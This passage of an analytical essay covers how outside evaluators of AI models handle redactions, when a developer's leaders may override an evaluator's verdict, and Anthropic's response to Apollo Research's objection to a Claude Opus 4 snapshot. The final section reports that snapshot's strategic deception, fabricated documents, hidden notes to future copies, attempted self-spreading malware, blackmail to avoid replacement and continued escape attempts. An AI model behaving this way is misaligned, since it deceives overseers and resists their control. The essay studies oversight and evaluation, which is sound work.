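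Suppose that each developer has a safety score for its model, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and wants the public to think the score is high. If the public assumes that silent developers have the average score of 50, every developer with a score above 50 will publish it. The remaining scores average 25, so developers with scores between 25 and 50 will publish too. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, and the public should assume that any developer still silent has that score.

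This argument, known as unravelling, implies that the public hardly needs disclosure laws, because suspicion alone will force developers to publish. But it holds only if disclosure is free and the public knows that the developer has a score.

Robert Verrecchia dropped the first requirement in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose publishing a score also reveals something to competitors, which harms the developer as much as losing 20 points of public esteem. Developers will then publish only scores above 40. The silent ones average 20, which is what a developer with a score of 40 would have left after publishing. Silence still indicates a low score, but not necessarily the lowest. If the harm rises to 50 points, nobody publishes, and silence reveals nothing about the score.

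Ronald Dye dropped the second requirement in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) by letting the seller sometimes have no information to disclose. Buyers then can't tell whether a silent seller has bad news or no news. In the running example, suppose that only half of all models get an outside evaluation, that the public can't tell which ones, and that developers publish every clearance and conceal every objection. Out of 1,000 models, 630 will have no published verdict. Of these, 500 had no evaluation, including 50 unsafe models, and 130 drew an objection, including 40 unsafe ones. The chance that a model without a published verdict is unsafe is 14.3%. If every model were evaluated and the public knew it, that chance would be 30.8%.

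Simply allowing an evaluator to say that it examined a model, or that something is missing from its report, makes it harder for a developer to hide evidence in this way. METR's right to disclose the redactions has this effect on Anthropic. Readers know that the evidence exists, so the remaining explanation for withholding it is the one in Verrecchia's model, that publishing it would be costly. McCandlish's defence is, in effect, that the cost is high.

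Suspicious readers also need to know what a developer would want to hide, which isn't obvious here. Rapid acceleration may alarm regulators but attract investors, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. If the redacted evidence pointed to faster progress than METR reported, Anthropic could have had a commercial reason to show it and a political reason to hide it. McCandlish has seen the evidence and agrees with METR, which is some corroboration, but he has both of those reasons too.

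### Sensitive findings and unfavourable ones

A developer allowed to redact confidential material can also use that right to remove embarrassing material. Suppose that 30 of an evaluator's 100 findings are unfavourable to the developer, that 50 are sensitive, and that unfavourable findings are as likely to be sensitive as the others. An honest developer redacts the 50 sensitive findings, 15 of which are unfavourable. A developer that also redacts everything unfavourable removes another 15, for a total of 65, including all 30 unfavourable findings.

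| What the developer redacts | Findings redacted | Share of redacted findings that are unfavourable | Share of published findings that are unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only sensitive findings | 50 | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitive findings and unfavourable ones | 65 | 46% | 0% |
| Only sensitive findings, when 80% of unfavourable findings are sensitive | 50 | 48% | 12% |

A reader who thinks the first two policies are equally likely should estimate a 39% chance that a given redacted finding is unfavourable. So even serious doubts about the developer's honesty raise the estimate by only nine percentage points.

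The last row is a complication, because unfavourable findings may be sensitive more often than favourable ones. For example, a working method for getting past a safeguard is both bad news and dangerous to publish. An honest developer's redactions could therefore contain as much bad news as a dishonest one's, and a reader who later learned that much of the redacted material was unfavourable couldn't infer bad faith.

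The published findings are more useful for judging the developer's motives. If the developer redacted only sensitive findings, and those were as likely to be unfavourable as the rest, ten published findings would all be favourable only about 3% of the time. A report with no unfavourable details should therefore make readers suspicious.

METR's report on Anthropic doesn't fit that pattern. It includes results for unreleased models, and Mowshowitz argues that any acceleration is much harder to see without them. Anthropic could have redacted these results because they weren't public. It had less control over METR's conclusion, so the publication of that conclusion is weaker evidence of Anthropic's good faith than the publication of the results.

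### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models. The table compares Transluce's and Apollo's terms with those METR had at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
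| Length | 11 weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Models | Internal data about unreleased models | Selected public and unreleased models | A handful, including at least one internal-only model |
| Contact with staff | About 15 interviews, with some topics off limits | Staff chosen by OpenAI | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
| What the developer may keep out of the report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
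| What the evaluator may say about the limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions, and when OpenAI declines to confirm something | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Apollo's terms forbid the second policy in the redaction example, under which a developer removes findings just because they are unfavourable. But OpenAI may still ask for an unfavourable finding to be removed if it is also confidential. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it will publish two reports, each including the questions it couldn't assess.

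OpenAI must attest to what its employees tell Apollo unless Apollo can prove it independently. This rule helps readers because a company's formal statement is harder to disown than an employee's remark. Apollo may also report a refusal to attest. The unravelling argument suggests that a refusal is a bad sign when confirming the fact would do OpenAI almost no harm, but means much less when the fact would reveal a trade secret.

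Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit. Transluce's staff can test at least one internal-only model and read its raw reasoning, but they can't publish results about any such model. Because this ban was in place before anyone knew the results and covers good and bad results alike, Transluce's silence about internal models won't be evidence that they are dangerous or that they are safe. Outsiders also have the least other information about these models.

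Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee, unlike the public, can check whether the public version is a fair summary. Transluce can also take disputes over redactions to the committee if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. This is a good arrangement for a board that wants to oversee its executives, but the public has to trust the committee.

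Under one of the other two agreements, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, using saved copies of the model, records of what it did in training and tests, and the logs of OpenAI's monitors. Under the other, Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns. Readers shouldn't infer much if Goodfire never publishes a warning, because warning the public isn't its main job.

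Evaluators can also withhold a finding temporarily. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could use. But until that period ends, the public can't distinguish an evaluator that found nothing from one that is waiting to publish, unless both must publish by a date set in advance.

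### Objections to the OpenAI agreements

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the agreements fell far short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what they are missing.

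If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may deter employees from complaining about OpenAI, especially after the company fired three researchers in October in a dispute that involved contact with outside evaluators. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Those grounds are broad, although each is reasonable in some cases.

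OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can get statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

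The critics are right about Altman's promise, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's point about standards is partly fair, since hardly anyone has done this before, but common standards for reporting an evaluator's working conditions do exist. Transluce plans to use one, AEF-1, published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI is running the programme voluntarily but insists that it doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. That seems reasonable, as long as readers don't mistake a narrow assessment for a broad one.

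### What a conclusion is worth without its evidence

Readers should distinguish between evidence the developer withheld from them and evidence it withheld from the evaluator. In the running example, the chance of danger is 30.8% after an objection and 2.7% after a clearance. These figures depend on how often the evaluator is right, so they don't change if the developer later removes the supporting pages, provided the evaluator saw everything and could state its conclusion freely. But if the developer hid the records that would have revealed half of the dangers the evaluator normally catches, the chance of danger after a clearance would be 7.7%, the same as with the captured evaluator, even if the developer let the evaluator publish everything it wrote.

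Redaction still does harm. Readers can't spot mistakes in evidence they can't see, and they learn less about how competent the evaluator is. They also can't tell how much the evaluator's evidence overlaps with their own, so they may count the same facts twice. Readers who were unsure of the evaluator's competence lose much more than those who already trusted it, because seeing the quality of its reasoning might have resolved their doubts.

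Some of METR's conclusions about Anthropic depend more on the hidden evidence than others. The public benchmark estimate of 1.9 is close to METR's overall judgement of about 2, so readers can see much of the basis for that conclusion. They have to trust METR more on its claims that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and that no bottleneck is in sight. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, so readers shouldn't assume that it would make the conclusion much more certain.

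METR may also have criticised the redactions less than it would have liked. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise them could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to understate how much the developer withheld.

An evaluator can help its readers most by listing what it asked for and didn't get. METR reported that Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases because it was too sensitive. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. Readers therefore know not to take METR's report as an endorsement of that division. They also shouldn't treat the dropped check as a concealed bad result, because METR hadn't reached any conclusion on it. Transluce's promise to publish which of its requests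 were declined should be similarly useful.

For each important conclusion, readers also need to know whether it would still hold without the redacted evidence. An evaluator could go further and report what it would have concluded from the public evidence alone. Suppose it said that the public evidence justified a 15% chance that a model was unsafe, and that all the evidence together justified 30.8%. Readers could work out that the hidden evidence had multiplied the odds that the model was unsafe by about 2.5, without learning anything a competitor could use. They would still have to trust the evaluator's judgement, but they would know how much of its conclusion depended on evidence they couldn't see.

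Disagreement within the evaluator's team is also useful to readers, and easy to disclose. METR said that its staff were not unanimous about the speed-up, so readers know that people who had seen the hidden evidence could still doubt the conclusion. But they cannot tell whether the evaluator described that evidence fairly. The best way to settle this is to let somebody else, such as a regulator or a second evaluator, read the full report under a duty of secrecy. That reader could then state publicly, in one sentence, whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

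## Deciding when to override

An overseer usually still has its own opinions after reading an evaluator's verdict and perhaps paying for some checks. Leaders who think their model is safe rarely change their minds just because an evaluator objects. Philosophers disagree about whether the leaders should let the verdict replace their own reasons or weigh the two together.

### Replacing one's own reasons

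Joseph Raz developed the idea of replacement for political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. A review of her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her as writing that an authority's belief gives a person a reason that replaces their other reasons and "is not simply added to them". She compares this to stopping at a red light. A driver in a hurry still has a reason to keep going, but stops because the law requires it and doesn't weigh the hurry against the law.

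Raz's main argument concerns track records. Suppose the evaluator is right about 80% of models, the leaders' own judgement is right about 60%, and the two make mistakes independently. They will disagree about 44% of models, and the evaluator will be right in 73% of those disagreements. If the leaders give their own opinion enough weight to override the evaluator in a quarter of these disagreements, and they pick that quarter no better than at random, they will be right about 75% of models instead of the 80% they would get by never overriding.

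Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to predict green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to guess when red is coming, predict green only 75% of the time, and are right about 62.5% of the time.

The philosopher Paulina Sliwa points out that someone who worries her judgement is biased can't fix it by thinking harder, because that thinking may be biased too. This seems a serious problem for leaders who would lose a lot of revenue by following an adverse verdict.

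### Weighing them instead

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, objects that replacement leaves people with no defence against an absurd verdict. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour, you should refuse. Zagzebski agrees, and says that you can stop regarding the doctor as an authority because you trust your belief about the pills more than your belief that she is a good guide to your health. Lackey replies that the order seems absurd only because of what else you know about pills, which replacement requires you to set aside. Comparing the order with that knowledge is still weighing the doctor's judgment against your own.

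Lackey also disputes the argument from track records. Someone who wanted to follow an authority every time could give its word enough weight to prevail over all other reasons, without discarding those reasons. Following the authority except when one knows it is wrong would also do better than always following it. In the example above, suppose the leaders override the evaluator in only a tenth of their disagreements, and are right in nine out of ten of those cases. They will then judge 83.5% of models correctly, which is more than the evaluator does.

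Lackey would treat experts as advisers, like the expert witnesses jurors hear from both sides. An adviser has to be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results tells him he has pancreatic cancer, relying on a competent colleague's word. Her statement is true, and she may even know it is, but she can't defend it if he challenges it. A safety officer who passes on an evaluator's one-line verdict puts the board in the patient's position, so the board should hear from the evaluator directly.

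A later article, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, continues the criticism with the case of an expert who preys on people's trust. People who have set aside their own reasons may have set aside the ones that would have warned them. An overseer with a captured evaluator may miss the warning signs in the same way.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends a narrower kind of replacement. If an expert has already considered all of a layperson's evidence and weighed it better than the layperson could, adding that evidence to the expert's judgement can only move the layperson away from the best available answer. The layperson's reasons are then like the red appearance of an object under a red lamp, which is no evidence of the object's colour once you know about the lamp.

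But Grundmann requires the layperson to have no reason to think that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on reasons from outside the field, or that the same evidence supports several equally rational answers. The expert's word also never replaces reasons from other fields, so a layperson can still reject an expert who contradicts himself, whom most other experts reject, or whose claim conflicts with another science. For example, a patient can refuse a prescription for 4,000 pills because she would have heard of such prescriptions if other doctors wrote them.

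Grundmann accepts that in an isolated community with no access to other doctors, it might be rational to believe that you should take the pills, although he adds that the stakes could justify demanding a second opinion first. He thinks this awkward consequence is tolerable because a feeling of absurdity is a bad guide to expert claims. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a car is behind one of three doors. After a player picks a door, the host opens another that doesn't hide the car and offers a switch to the third. Switching raises the chance of winning from one in three to two in three, but about 85% of people refuse.

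Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that laypeople can usually assume an expert has considered their reasons. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor said "Nonsense", told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, but he could not know whether the instructor had thought about his calculations. Readers of a heavily redacted report likewise cannot tell whether the experts considered their reasons.

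Jäger also questions the worry about double counting. He argues that if I believe something for a certain reason, and learn that an expert believes it partly for the same reason, the expert's belief is a further fact that I can add to my own reason. That doesn't seem to follow, because distinct facts can carry much of the same information. In the earlier example, leaders who counted test results that the evaluator had already read thought their evidence favoured safety by 6 to 1, when the new evidence favoured it by little more than 2 to 1.

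Raz and Zagzebski are right about evidence that the evaluator has already weighed competently, and Lackey is right about evidence the evaluator hasn't seen. Lackey's policy of overriding only when one knows better is best for people who can tell when they do, but people who are bad at telling will do better with something closer to Raz's rule.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described the clearest case for an override in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A sociologist's equation uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would drop the prediction.

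The equation leaves out broken legs because they are rare. Nobody in the sample used to build it had one, so the sociologist couldn't have estimated their effect from the data. He can still take the professor's broken leg into account, since everyone knows that a badly injured person avoids most outings. The override is a good one because the doctor can confirm the injury, the equation omits it, and it is almost enough by itself to predict that the professor will stay home. A rumour that the professor has been tired lately would also be missing from the equation, but it would be far too weak to justify an override.

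Meehl wasn't recommending frequent overrides. He had found about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical methods, and the statistical methods did at least as well in every one. Many of his colleagues believed that statistics about groups couldn't settle an individual case because each patient was unique. Meehl quoted the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. In Allport's view, that delinquent is certain to reoffend or certain not to, and we would know which if we knew all the causes.

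AI developers could object that a new model is never quite like the ones an evaluator has examined before. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) answers this kind of argument by pointing out that someone forced to play Russian roulette once would still prefer a gun with one bullet to a gun with five, even though the event is unique. The paper also reports that clinicians who were free to depart from a statistical prediction found too many exceptions and made more wrong corrections than right ones.

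Even a modest tendency to imagine exceptions can produce that result. Suppose 2 of every 100 objections involve a real exception, and the leaders always notice it. If they also mistakenly see an exception in 15 of the other 98 cases, 15 of their 17 overrides will be unjustified.

Experience may not teach leaders to stop making groundless overrides. In the running example, 69% of the models that draw an objection are safe, so leaders who override at random will usually be right. If one unsafe model in ten causes a disaster, each groundless override has about a 3% chance of ending in one. After 20 such overrides, the leaders would still have a 54% chance of having seen no disaster. If they saw none, they would probably conclude that they had good instincts, although the expected loss from each override was about 24 units higher than from following the verdict.

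### How people use advice

Psychologists can measure how much people listen to advice by asking them to estimate a number, showing them somebody else's estimate, and then asking for a final answer. Suppose you guess that the Suez Canal opened in 1850, an adviser says 1870, and you settle on 1856. You moved 6 of the 20 years toward the adviser's estimate, so you gave the advice a weight of 30%.

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked participants for the dates of historical events. Participants gave their own first guess more weight than the advice, and they were quicker to lose trust in an adviser who made mistakes than to gain trust in a good one. A 2022 meta-analysis by Phoebe Bailey and colleagues of more than 100 datasets found that people gave advice an average weight of a little under 40%. The best weight is 50% if the adviser is as good as you are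 and makes independent mistakes, and higher if the adviser is better.

The usual explanation is that people can see the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the adviser's. This applies especially to an overseer, who knows its own arguments in detail and may have received only a summary of the evaluator's.

Some studies found that people distrust algorithms, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite among laypeople, who relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from a person. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. This is worrying for AI developers, whose leaders are experts in a neighbouring subject and may be especially sure of themselves.

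These experiments mostly involve guesses about numbers, with little at stake and no responsibility for the result. They are good evidence that people underweight advice by default, but they can't show how often a board with weeks to think will do so.

### Managers and judges who overrode

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied real hiring decisions at 15 firms that had begun testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. Introducing the test raised new employees' average time in the job by about 15%. Managers who more often hired a yellow applicant when a green one was available ended up with employees who left sooner. If those managers had been spotting qualities that the test missed, their employees should have stayed longer.

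*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is a more detailed study of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested for a new crime and recommended release or detention, but the judges often ignored its recommendations.

A judge who overrides the algorithm may be stricter or more lenient than it is, which is a difference in values and not a mistake. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, and more of them go on to miss court or commit crimes than would have among the 70% the algorithm would have picked, her overrides have made outcomes worse.

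The researchers also had missing outcomes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. An overseer has the same problem with models it withholds. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate what similar defendants detained by strict judges would have done. AI developers can't do this, because they have no set of interchangeable models that other developers release more freely.

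On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They had similar experience and political affiliations, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse ones on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also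 gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

So some people can spot "broken legs", the exceptional cases that justify an override, but in this study only one in ten could. Nobody, including the people themselves, could have identified this group by seniority or by how rarely they overrode. The researchers needed a large set of known outcomes to pick them out. An overseer that has made only a dozen release decisions can't know whether it is in that group.

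The research on doctors that Angelova and colleagues summarise is more mixed. One study found that most departures from guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, had no measurable justification in the patients' responses to treatment. Another found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other people to follow medication guidelines, perhaps because they know more.

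People can also follow recommendations for bad reasons. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges expecting less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm had recommended it. A clearance gives a developer's leaders the same protection, so they may be too ready to follow clearances as well as to override objections.

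All these studies of overrides concern formulas whose accuracy researchers could measure over many similar decisions. An outside evaluator judging a rare catastrophe may be much less reliable than a bail algorithm, which would make overriding it less of a mistake. But unlike a formula, an evaluator can reconsider when told a new fact. Nobody would have needed to override the sociologist's equation if it could have taken the broken leg into account. An overseer with a decisive fact should therefore give it to the evaluator before overriding it and ask whether the verdict still stands.

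### The US drug regulator and its committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) more closely resembles an overseer with an outside evaluator. It asks committees of independent experts to vote in public on difficult questions, such as whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks, and then makes its own decision.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) found that the FDA departed from its committees' recommendations about a fifth of the time between 2008 and 2015, and that it was stricter than the committee in roughly three quarters of those cases. By contrast, Daval and colleagues (2023), who looked only at drugs from 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA approved about 97% of the new drugs that a committee had supported and about a third of those that a committee had voted against. They also counted later decisions, so some of those approvals may have come after the company ran another trial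 and gave the agency better evidence than the committee had seen.

Neither study can show who was right. The FDA also has thousands of scientific staff and can reanalyse a company's data, so its overrides are probably better informed than most boards'. Even so, its best-known override in recent years is hard to defend.

Aducanumab is an antibody that Biogen developed to treat Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested that neither would succeed. It then examined the full data and found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% less than patients on a placebo. The other trial, which had the same design, showed no benefit.

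In November 2020 the FDA asked its committee whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug anyway, and three members of the committee resigned.

The FDA said in its defence that it had answered a different question from the committee. It used accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aducanumab clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the FDA decided that this met that standard. The committee had voted on the evidence that the drug slowed patients' decline, but nobody had asked it to vote on whether removing amyloid was reasonably likely to do so.

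A regulator can reasonably override a verdict because the evaluator considered a different question. But at the committee's meeting, an FDA official said the agency was not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. The agency changed its approach after the vote and never asked the committee whether amyloid predicts benefit, although the members knew a great deal about that question and seven months passed between the meeting and the approval. There was also good reason to want an independent answer, since a congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with Biogen, including on a joint briefing document for the committee.

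Later events haven't settled whether the FDA was right. The European regulator declined to approve aducanumab, Medicare would pay for it only in clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024 before finishing the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Two other drugs that remove amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, have since modestly slowed patients' decline in more convincing trials, so the agency may have been partly right about amyloid. That wouldn't make its procedure sound, because an overseer that changes the question after experts give an unwelcome answer can justify almost any override.

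### A test for an override

An overseer needs a rule that allows overrides in real broken-leg cases, where the experts missed a decisive fact, without relying on its own sense of when it has found one. The evidence supports accepting only four grounds for an override.

| Ground | What the overseer has to show | What doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| New information | A fact that the evaluator didn't have, that other people can confirm, and that bears on the danger it reported | Results the evaluator had already read, or a general impression that the model is fine |
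| A question outside the evaluator's scope | Which part of the verdict depends on something the evaluator didn't examine or has no special knowledge of | Calling the evaluator's finding a matter of opinion |
| A changed object | What has changed since the evaluator's tests, and evidence that the change removes the problem | A new version number, or a plan to fix the problem later |
| A shown error | A specific mistake, confirmed by the evaluator or another qualified body, that is big enough to affect the verdict | The well-known limits of AI testing in general |

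Information that the evaluator lacked can justify overriding its judgment. In Paul Meehl's example, a statistical prediction that a man will go to the movies should be set aside on learning that he has just broken his leg. Similarly, an evaluator might report that a model tried to copy itself to another server, without knowing that one of the developer's engineers had instructed it to do so in a separate exercise. The log of that instruction would be decisive, and understanding it would take no expertise.

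Scope is the easiest ground for overriding an evaluator to abuse, as the aducanumab case shows. It is strongest when the evaluator's advice against release includes a view about how much risk is acceptable. The leaders may accept the finding but disagree about the acceptable level of risk, provided they wrote down their own threshold before they saw the verdict. If the evaluator didn't consider a technical question, the leaders should ask the evaluator to consider it or find someone else who can.

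After an objection in the running example, the model has a 30.8% chance of being unsafe. If the developer then tries to repair the fault, the leaders should release the model only if they are more than about 70% sure that the repair worked and did no other damage. Developers are often that confident in their own repairs, which is a reason to have the evaluator repeat the test that the model failed.

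Errors are common in long reports, and most don't matter. If an evaluator says that a model gave dangerous help in 30 of 100 attempts, and the leaders find that 3 of the 30 answers were harmless, the verdict should stand. They should reject it if all 30 answers came from the wrong model. Rejecting the verdict doesn't show that the model is safe, though, so leaders who would have withheld the model without an evaluator should still withhold it.

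If the leaders have one of these grounds, they may reconsider the decision. To override it, they also need strong enough evidence, which in the running example means evidence that favours safety by more than about 4.4 to 1.

Disagreeing with an evaluator's conclusion is not sufficient grounds for overriding it. Leaders who read the same transcripts as the evaluator and find them less worrying have not supplied a new fact or identified a mistake. They may be right, but having reasons to disagree is not enough, since the bail judges had reasons too. The leaders can still send their reading to the evaluator or pay a second body to criticise the verdict, and either step may reveal a new fact or a mistake that would justify an override.

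### Writing it down and letting others review it

Before the verdict arrives, the overseer should write down its own estimate of the danger, the level of risk it would accept, which findings would change its mind, and what it would regard as a serious flaw in the evaluators' methods. If it then objects to a method after an adverse result, it can check whether the objection is new. It should also ask whether it would have raised the same objection if the evaluators had cleared the model. Tests that are too unrealistic to show that a model is dangerous may also be too unrealistic to show that it is safe.

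If the overseer decides to override, it should state the ground, the evidence, and what the evaluator said when it saw that evidence. It should also name an event that would show the override was a mistake, preferably one that could happen within months. Someone with no stake in the release should then check whether the statement meets the test. This reviewer doesn't have to be able to judge the model, because establishing that the evaluator never saw a particular log is much easier than establishing that a model is safe.

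Ward (2017), in *Expert testimony, law and epistemic authority*, notes that courts generally, and rightly, try to avoid the kind of deference Zagzebski describes. A court must give public reasons for its decisions, and "the expert said so" is a poor reason to give someone going to prison. An overseer that follows a verdict under this test can give the better reason that it looked for grounds to depart from the verdict and found none.

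### Objections to the test

Lackey's problem of the absurd verdict remains. An evaluator might reach a conclusion that everyone at the developer finds ridiculous but that fits none of the four grounds for overriding. Grundmann's answer works in most such cases, because a truly ridiculous verdict will usually contradict itself, conflict with well-established facts from another field, or strike other evaluators as ridiculous too. Any of these would be evidence of an error. If the leaders find none of them, their sense of absurdity is probably misleading, like the feeling that switching doors makes no difference in the Monty Hall problem.

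The test will sometimes make an overseer follow a verdict that it correctly believes to be wrong. How much harm this does depends on which kind of verdict is wrong. In the running example, overriding without good reason has an expected loss of 24 units if the verdict was an objection, but only about 7 if it was a clearance, because a safe model then usually stays unreleased. A developer should therefore need weaker grounds to hold back a model that an evaluator has cleared than to release one that drew an objection. It should still write down its reasons, since an overseer that ignores every clearance is wasting its money on the evaluator.

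The test may be too strict for the few overseers with unusually good judgement. The best bail judges would have done worse if they had been forbidden to override on judgement alone. But those judges had hundreds of outcomes that could have proved their skill, and an overseer that wants the same freedom should have to prove its skill too. Major releases are too rare for that, but the overseer could practise on an evaluator's minor recommendations, such as warnings that users will get around a particular filter, which can often be checked within weeks. If it overrode 40 of those and was right about 35, it would have a reasonable claim to more discretion on similar questions, though not yet on rare catastrophes.

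## How AI developers have answered adverse outside verdicts

Outsiders can rarely apply this test to a real release, because developers seldom publish both an objection and their reply to it. Anthropic published both in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which describes the model and its safety tests, includes Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version and Anthropic's response.

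### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own testing. Apollo tested an early snapshot, a copy of the model saved during training, for its tendency and ability to commit sabotage. The tests used invented situations and instructions that invited the model to reason about deceiving people. The snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception when questioned about it. In some tests it fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading malicious software.

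Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and didn't believe the snapshot was capable enough to cause catastrophic harm by scheming. But the snapshot schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally".

Anthropic agreed with most of the findings, which it said largely matched what its own staff had seen. It called the increase in bad behaviour over an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, highly concerning. It attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to a fault it hadn't yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests. The snapshot far too readily obeyed harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. Anthropic later intervened several times in the training and restored a relevant dataset it had accidentally left out.

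Anthropic also criticised the tests. Most of them told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used a typical prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The scenarios had artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", which made it hard to tell how much risk the model would pose in real use.

The final model never went through Apollo's tests. Anthropic relied instead on its own tests of similar scenarios, including some run by an automated auditing tool, and concluded that the model behaved roughly like its other deployed models.

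### Whether Anthropic overrode Apollo

Apollo had advised against deploying one snapshot, but Anthropic released a different version, on which Apollo had given no verdict. On a strict reading, the public release therefore didn't override Apollo's advice.

That reading is too generous if both versions had the problem. A developer can reasonably depart from a verdict because the model has changed only if there is evidence that the change removed what the evaluator objected to. Anthropic had some evidence, since it had found and worked on a specific fault. But it admitted that this fault didn't explain all of Apollo's findings, and its own tests of the final model still found some alarming behaviour. In a test much like the blackmail experiment described earlier, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when emails said that the AI system replacing it shared its values.

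The final model would also usually continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed one was already under way. Anthropic had started training specifically against this behaviour very late, and it was still largely present. The company argued that such extreme actions were rare, hard to provoke and almost always done openly, and that its security could stop an escape by a model of this ability. Those are reasonable grounds for accepting the risk, but weaker grounds for thinking that Apollo would have withdrawn its objection.

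Repeating Apollo's tests would have been the obvious way to find out. Suppose the leaders in the running example repair a model after an objection and are 80% sure that the repair worked. The chance of danger falls from 30.8% to 6.2%, so they should release the model if they can't learn any more. But a conclusive test of the repaired model would still be worth 6.2 units, slightly less than the 6.9 units it was worth before the repair. Apollo's tests weren't conclusive, but they already existed, so repeating them should have been fairly easy.

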